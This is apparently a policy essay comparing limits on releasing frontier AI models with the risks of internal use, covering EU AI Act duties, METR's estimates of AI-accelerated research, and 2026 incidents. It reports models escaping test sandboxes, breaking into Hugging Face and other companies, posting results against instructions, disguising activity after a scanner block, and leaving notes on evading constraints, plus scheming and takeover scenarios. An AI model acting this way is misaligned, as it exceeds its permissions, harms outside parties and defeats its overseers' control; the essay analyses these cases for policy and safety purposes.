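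### What the guidelines and the Code of Practice require before release

When a company intends to sell a model in the EU, its duties begin before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. From then on, the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk. Before the run starts, the company should estimate how much computing power it will need, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10^25 operations.

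Officials may therefore learn of a particular model while it is still in training, whereas the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify only the developers. Early notice helps with the lack of information, one of the three gaps Kwon and Casper identify. But it may not help with a model the company never meant to sell. The European Commission's FAQ describes the duty to notify as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", so the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

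The guidelines could also bring many in-house models under the Act in another way. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, both before and after release. Suppose a company sells a version that refuses harmful requests and keeps a more capable version from the same run for its engineers. On this approach, the two seem to be a single model that the company has already placed on the market, so its duties would cover the in-house version even without recital 97. To avoid this, the company would have to pre-train the in-house model separately.

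These early duties are harder to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before marketing. The provisions fit together if a company that markets a model must also answer for how it handled the risks during development. But if the company never markets the model, those duties may never apply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, observes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply during development but did not explain them significantly in the guidelines. It adds that every example in the final guidelines of placing a model on the market involves the Union or European market. This supports the narrower reading, although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

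The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the duties in more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or persuade the Commission that other measures are adequate. Its safety chapter comes closer to limiting internal use than anything in the American state laws. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, use or offer a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of the model. Unlike SB 53, the chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk.

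However, each signatory to the Code sets its own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and so justify weaker safeguards there. The Code also applies only to models that the Act already covers, so a signatory that believes its in-house model is outside the Act can choose not to apply the Code to it.

Under the Code, officials get their information mainly from the Model Report, which a signatory must provide when it places a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. The company must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has gained new tools.

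Kwon and Casper expect that, for models kept in-house, officials will mainly see the developer's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. This may be too pessimistic, because if recital 97 means that using a model internally places it on the market, the full report should also be due then. A company that accepted the Commission's 2024 reading would have to tell officials what its in-house model can do, in far more detail than California's summaries require.

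### Enforcement since August 2026

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. In the first year after the duties took effect, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully carried it out. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all the duties, including through fines.

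The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reported that the AI Office would gain three significant powers on that date. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

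The AI Office's power to demand documents or an evaluation would work as well for an unreleased model as for a public one, but the office can't usefully recall a model that has never left the company. It would have to ask for measures to reduce the risk, which could plausibly include limits on what staff do with the model. The company could respond that the Act does not cover the model and leave the courts to decide. The AI Office is not publicly known to have used any of these powers on an unreleased model, although it could have asked a company for documents without announcing it.

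## How internal AI research can outrun a limit on release

In the opening case, some engineers leave the withheld model working overnight on the design of its successor. This is AI research automation, the use of AI models to build better AI models, and a limit on release does not restrict it. If automation speeds up research enough, the company can obey the law while its best in-house model moves further ahead of anything the public can use.

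### How a withheld model helps build the next one

Much of the research behind a frontier model is trying small changes. A researcher thinks of a different way to reward the model during training, writes the code, tests it on a small model and compares the result with the old method. Most changes fail, and the successful ones go into the next large training run. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers". Each one lets a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power.

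The withheld model can take over parts of this routine, such as writing the code for an experiment, starting the run, reading the results and suggesting what to try next. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI help. If more experiments yield more multipliers, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. Engineers then switch to that model for their daily work, and the cycle repeats.

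Amodei said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future", The Straits Times reports. A limit on release has the same weakness whether or not people still make the important choices in each cycle. If the successor is also over the threshold, the company cannot release it either, and the public sees neither the successor nor the model used to build it.

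Anthropic's recent models show how much progress a company can make without releasing its models, although no law made Anthropic hold these back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. It attributes the company's faster progress to these internal models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

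### What a six-month bar on release could hide

Suppose a law bars a company from releasing its new model for six months, and using the model internally doubles the pace of the company's research. During those six months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old pace. When the ban ends, its internal research is that far ahead of the model it may now sell, although lawmakers meant to hold the public version back by six months.

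The result depends directly on the speed-up. At 1.3 times the old pace, the company would gain 7.8 months of progress, and at three times it would gain 18. The example also holds the pace constant. The company would gain more than 12 months if each new model made research faster, and less if lost sales forced it to cut its research budget.

If the law limits only a model's release, using it internally becomes more attractive relative to other lawful uses. A frontier model can earn money from customers and speed up the developer's own research, and a ban on release takes away only the customer revenue. The company could also use the withheld model to improve weaker models that fall below the threshold, and sell those.

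A company's incentive to keep its best models in house is limited, because sales help pay for research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an economic loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data to produce better models. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. A release limit weakens that loop, so a company with large reserves or patient investors could keep its best models in house for much longer than one that depends on this year's sales. For a company with that kind of funding, a release limit may change who benefits from the model without slowing development much.

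### Why AI-written code is a poor measure of speed

The six-month example assumed that research ran twice as fast. The most widely quoted figures on AI research automation concern code, and they cannot establish a speed-up of that size, because coding is only part of the job. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *a*, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*a*).

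The formula divides the old time by the new. If a project used to take one unit of time, the unaccelerated part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*a*. When AI does half the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast.

| Share of the work accelerated | AI does it 2 times faster | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it instantly |
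|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share *p* refers to working time, which can't be inferred from a count of lines of code. If researchers spend a quarter of their time coding, a model that writes every line instantly makes them only a third faster. Time spent checking the model's code reduces the gain further. But the formula assumes that researchers do the same work as before, so it can understate the benefit if faster coding lets them run experiments they would once have skipped.

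In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, and that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, accepts that this does not amount to eight times as much research. But he calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. His result depends mostly on the assumption about code quality, since a model can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

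Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure covers more than coding, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also does not show how much longer people would have taken to do the same work, so it does not measure how much Claude sped up research.

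In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such a system could take over a large share of the work but save only a modest amount of time if researchers had to keep stepping in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

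Staff surveys give higher numbers but are even harder to interpret. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

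### METR's estimate of a near doubling

A more direct method is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of how people work. METR did this at Anthropic over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data that outsiders do not normally get. Its findings appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

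The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team reached this conclusion, but Brinsa notes that they were not unanimous.

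Acceleration alone does not show that AI was responsible. METR is confident that Anthropic did not accelerate by scaling up training compute faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the help still consists of assisting human researchers. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already described AI as advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

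In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate of their own speed-up, about 12 times on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling for the company.

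Progress in capability comes from compute multipliers and from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration must come from the multipliers. If the two sources used to contribute equally, the multipliers must accumulate three times as fast for total progress to double. With other plausible starting shares, Cotra gets a figure nearer 2.5, and she uses a range of 2 to 3.

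Finding multipliers takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour if experimental compute stays fixed, so the company needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour to find multipliers two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a speed-up of about ten times.

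Her figure is close to what staff reported in the Slack polls, but this offers limited confirmation because the polls are weak evidence and she calls her own estimate very uncertain. Her calculation is more useful for explaining why very large gains in individual productivity can produce only a doubling in model progress.

### Whether Anthropic's figures contradict METR's

Anthropic's published estimates were lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times, without claiming a sustained doubling. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

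Most of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the choice of models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's number is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Both figures fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The published estimates of the speed-up therefore do not conflict. They cover different models at different dates, while the pace was changing.

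The wording of the August report is disputed. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

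The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy, uses it as a threshold. As Cotra describes the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes it already has.

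A difference in baselines could explain part of this disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI made much difference. If that rate was higher than METR's average, progress could be twice the average without being twice the policy's baseline. The effect of a law with a similar threshold could also depend on which months the company chose for comparison, and on models that only the company can test.

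Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his full reply, in which he defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

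### The case for a smaller or temporary speed-up

Sceptics can point to METR's own calculations. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A six-month bar on release would hide 6.6 months of progress at 1.1 times the old pace and 8.4 months at 1.4 times. At the lower figure, the limit would work almost as lawmakers intended.

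Anthropic's scores may also have risen quickly for reasons that have little to do with automation. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had been behind on the Epoch index and might simply have caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that Anthropic may have trained a much larger model and so made gains sooner than it otherwise would have. METR's finding on training compute counts against this second explanation, but the evidence behind it is redacted, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

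Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers another explanation, for the industry as a whole. Its researchers fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. This could explain some of the earlier acceleration, but it is a less convincing explanation for the continued rise at Anthropic in 2026, when the scores of several successive internal models stayed on the faster trend.

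The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks developers find easiest to train for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that most economic work requires. A company's progress could speed up sharply on narrow abilities while remaining ordinary on broad ones. This is only partly reassuring for a limit on release, because a threshold for cyberattack ability may concern the kind of skill that improves fastest.

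The strongest objection is that computing power limits how fast research can go. Even if a model writes the code for ten times as many experiments, they still have to run on chips, and faster coding doesn't supply more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time, the formula caps the overall speed-up at a factor of two, however good the model becomes. Nobody yet knows how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that the paper cites was inconclusive.

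Other limits could end a speed-up after it has begun. AI may quickly improve some parts of model training but not others, and the unimproved parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level programs that run on the chips are already 50% efficient, perfecting them could only double their efficiency. They expect such effects to produce temporary "growth spurts".

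Their paper also asks a harder question than whether AI speeds up research, namely whether the speed-up can sustain itself without any growth in human labour or computing power. They define algorithmic efficiency as the ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and they add up two effects of a 1% improvement in it:

(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1.

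Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The first term measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in traditional industries it is well below 1. The product in the second term measures the feedback loop through AI itself. If the total exceeds 1, each gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by a larger percentage, and progress accelerates on its own. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

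With the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% estimate relies on gains reported by engineers, which may be too high, and it predates METR's assessment.

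This conclusion is compatible with a near doubling in the pace of research at Anthropic, because AI can speed up a company's research that much while the company still needs ever more chips to sustain the pace. METR looked for such obstacles and found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. A limit on release could also loosen the constraint on computing power, which sceptics consider the most important one. A company that may not offer its newest model to customers can use the chips that would have served them for experiments instead, at least until lost revenue reduces what it can spend on new chips.

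## Whether internal use is a greater risk than release

Limits on release are based on the assumption that a model can do little harm to the public while only its developer uses it. In 2026, models that developers were training or testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations, which disproves that assumption. The break-ins don't show that internal use is more dangerous than release, because which is more dangerous depends on the kind of harm.

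### Break-ins by models in training and testing

The worst of these incidents was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was giving several models a hard cybersecurity test, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. Its agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found unapproved ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' computers for answers to the test.

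The agents first took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Then, over several days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's version of the test would accept, but they had read online about a stricter version and kept going.

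A limit on release could not have applied to a model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Nor could it have applied in a second incident, in which an unreleased model published its results against instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, it took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub.

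The incident doesn't seem to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Other entrants saw the method before OpenAI took the post down, and a series of later record entries cited it. Any loss fell on OpenAI, whose model had given away a research result. But the model had crossed a boundary that OpenAI had set, and earlier models had given up at the same point.

The other break-ins happened in tests involving Irregular, an Israeli firm that examines the security of AI models. The exercises used fictional companies. Because of setup errors, the test environments were connected to the internet, though the developers believed they were not.

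Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found its own cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three models each gained access to real systems while trying to complete a hacking exercise. Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

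Anthropic's prospectus later put the number of models at four and the length of their sessions on live systems at 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In one session, a model changed a third party's system settings and accessed an individual's personal data.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that a Google model gained access to three companies in May by guessing a password or using credentials it found online. Google said the model stopped each time and did no damage. Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need to tell the public. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that a Meta model breached one company and changed that company's internal systems. Unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

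A ban on releasing these models would not have stopped the tests. Opus 4.7 reached outside users, but the break-in happened in a test that Anthropic could have run without any customers. A limit that treated any outsider's access as release might have applied if Irregular's staff could use the models directly. But it would also block most independent testing. SB 53 avoids that problem by excluding access given mainly for evaluation.

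### How much the incidents prove

These cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular described the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. The Irish Times also links the firm to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's account places that break-in in OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the cases, reporting that configuration errors gave the Meta and Anthropic models internet access, whereas the OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown flaw. The Hugging Face case is therefore the best evidence that a model can break out of a closed environment, while the Irregular cases show what models did when someone had failed to close the environment.

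Incidents of this kind were rare per run. Anthropic found six runs that breached real systems among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that runs millions of tests would still have about 43 such runs per million. But the rate depended on a setup error that Anthropic has since tried to prevent, so it doesn't predict future incidents.

OpenAI's wider review found many more cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had contacted dozens of outside parties about its models' behaviour during training and evaluation. In some cases, models got past access controls. In others, described as "agent spam", they posted material on outside websites that someone had to clean up. Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also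 interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case it has found.

Nearly all of this happened while developers were training or testing models, so a rule on internal deployment that exempted testing would not have covered it, just as a limit on release did not. OpenAI monitored practical work more closely than testing. Before July, it used monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to the tests that led to the break-in.

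There is less public evidence of harm from internal deployment itself. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model after several failures that earlier tests had not caught. In one, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, then disguised what it was doing when a security scanner blocked the attempt. Anthropic also found Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour during monitored internal use. Neither developer reports harm to an outsider in these cases on the scale of the break-in at Hugging Face.

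### Why a model may be more dangerous in house

The 2026 cases give unusually direct evidence about safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. The company also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did.

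Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a developer has to remove certain safeguards to test what a model can do. The figures are therefore better evidence for the need to contain tests than for a claim about all internal use. But Stix and colleagues give reasons, beyond the gain in performance, to expect weaker protection in ordinary work as well. A company loses customers and reputation when a public product fails, but may lose neither when the failure is in house. It therefore has less reason to test a model before staff use it, and they may discover its flaws in the course of their work.

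A developer has some reason to be careful with internal use, because its own code and research are at risk. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a model that its staff liked, which slowed their work. But a failure can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Broader permissions increase the risk further. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read, write and execute. If a model writes its successor's training code and can also put that code into use without a person's approval, it can change the process that produces and checks future models.

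Outsiders can seldom see failures that happen inside a company, so they depend on the developer to discover them. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least 10 weeks after it happened. Government attention also centres on release. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the US Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, though the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Officials who examine models shortly before release may never see a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

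### Loss of control through AI research

Stix and colleagues described two scenarios in April 2025, more than a year before these incidents came to light. In the first, a developer loses control of a model it uses for AI research.

The scenario begins with a misaligned model. Its developers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour by mistake, or it may behave well in training but differently in new situations. Stix and colleagues are most worried about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

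In their example, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it larger projects and more freedom. It then meets obstacles, such as long reviews of its experiments and staff who argue over its objectives. Each time it quietly gets round a rule or obtains extra resources, it makes more progress, and its training reinforces the behaviour. Gaining resources and avoiding oversight become stable habits that could eventually displace the original task. By then the model has helped to build its successors and may have altered the systems that monitor it. When staff notice, copies may be running all over the company, and it may be very hard to regain control.

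Speed makes each of these steps harder to catch. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third every year. They then suppose that a model raises the annual factor from 3 to 9. A year's worth of the old progress now takes *t* years, where

9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5.

This halves the time, so it doubles the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling. A doubling is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, but METR measured capabilities, which also depend on computing power. Staff in the example have half as long to examine each model before its successor replaces it. A developer in a race may also replace a model as soon as a better one exists, even if staff haven't finished examining it.

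A model could do serious damage without escaping or taking over anything. Transformer describes one that adjusts a few numbers, hides an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards a dead end. Such small distortions are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer in advance. If the affected experiments concern safety, the company may conclude that a dangerous successor is safe.

The events of 2026 resemble the early steps of the scenario. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Some agents also abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an in-house OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on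 how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

The later steps have much less support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and their written reasoning was open enough for monitors to identify the problem afterwards. The agents also hindered one another, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Anthropic saw no sign in its own cases that a model was pursuing a separate goal. This is evidence that those models were not scheming. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, because a model that hid its goals well would leave fewer traces.

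### Undetected concentration of power

In the second scenario, the danger comes from people who control a model that obeys them. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that uses AI to do most of its research and pulls far ahead through better software alone. It doesn't need to buy unusual amounts of hardware, so outsiders miss the usual warning signs. The company can then copy its AI workers at will and outcompete firms staffed by people in almost any business. Regulators and trade unions respond too slowly to limit its influence.

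The extreme version is a coup. An executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to the company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps without planning to at first. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. With sufficiently capable AI, a small group could do without most of them. The paper also considers a slower path, in which a government comes to depend on a company's models for its most important decisions and the company gains political power that nobody voted to give it.

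None of the 2026 incidents resembles this scenario. The scenario requires models that outperform top human experts in areas such as persuasion and military command, and it assumes that better software can put one company far ahead of the rest. If research needs ever more chips, as many sceptics of rapid acceleration argue, the company would need funding to build data centres that outsiders can see.

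A limit on release could make internal use more dangerous. If the law keeps the strongest model from the public, the developer's staff can still use it while competitors, journalists and officials can't. Release would narrow this gap in access, though only partly, since the developer may keep a better version for itself.

### Stolen weights and disloyal staff

Stix and colleagues leave theft and most misuse out of their scenarios, but both affect how the risks of internal use compare with those of release. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without monitoring and train away its refusals, so theft is in effect a release to someone the developer would never have chosen. The weights can be stolen from the first checkpoint onward, so a limit on release does nothing to prevent theft.

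Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to delay training a new model while it strengthened its protection against theft, NDTV reports. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear from that total how many of the issues could have given an attacker access to the weights.

OpenAI staff warned executives and the board that too many people could read internal documentation, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and that the shared code store does not contain model weights. The article also reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October. Prosecutors accuse him of planting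 a recording device in a conference room used by executives, and court documents allege that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel. These allegations are unproven, and looking up travel plans does not require a very capable model. A disloyal employee could attempt far more with an over-threshold model that lacked refusals. Transformer gives the examples of an insider directing a model to carry out a large cyberattack, or using it to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

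Release creates a way to copy a model without stealing it. Attackers sent Google's Gemini chatbot more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning in a rival system, according to eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*. Copying a model through prompts is slower than theft and yields only an imitation. It also leaves a record, so the developer can identify suspicious queries and block them.

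### Why release may be more dangerous

A developer with a few thousand employees may have many millions of customers, and it knows very little about most of them. For deliberate misuse, the expected number of successful attackers is roughly

users × share who are malicious × share of those whom the safeguards fail to stop.

Suppose a released model has 100 million users, and one in a million wants to carry out a serious attack. That makes 100 attackers, of whom one succeeds if the safeguards stop 99%. Suppose also that 2,000 of the company's employees use a version with no refusals, and one in 10,000 is malicious. The expected number of internal attackers is 0.2, and no safeguards stop them from succeeding. On these invented figures, release is five times as dangerous as internal use. If the public safeguards stopped 99.9% of attackers, the expected number of successful attackers among the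 public would drop to 0.1, and internal use would be twice as dangerous as release.

The calculation counts every attacker equally, although an insider with access to the weights might do more damage than a customer. It does show how the public version can be the greater danger despite much better safeguards. So many people try to attack it that the safeguards have to stop all but a tiny share of them to make up for the difference.

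Developers' decisions in 2026 suggest that they take the risk of release seriously. Anthropic considered Mythos so capable at hacking that it gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Amodei postponed some launches in November because the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. He also delayed one model's full internal deployment, so the company evidently saw risks in internal use as well as in release. People outside the laboratories are already trying to use AI for attacks, and Fortune reported in May that Google had disrupted hackers who were doing so.

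None of the 2026 incidents described here involved biology, so for biological weapons, comparing internal use with release depends on reasoning about who has access. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build such a weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A developer's staff probably includes very few people who want a biological weapon, while a large enough public will include some. Those people also gain more from expert help than a trained biologist would. One successful attack could kill a great many people, so even a small failure rate in the safeguards on a released model would be hard to accept.

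Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's control over it. In a hosted release, the company can suspend an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model within hours. Once the weights are published, anyone can keep a copy and remove its refusals, and a recall would work only on people who chose to comply. In the example above, all 100 attackers would then have an unrestricted model, 500 times the expected number of attackers inside the company. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in an in-house model, it can still take the model away from its engineers, as OpenAI did.

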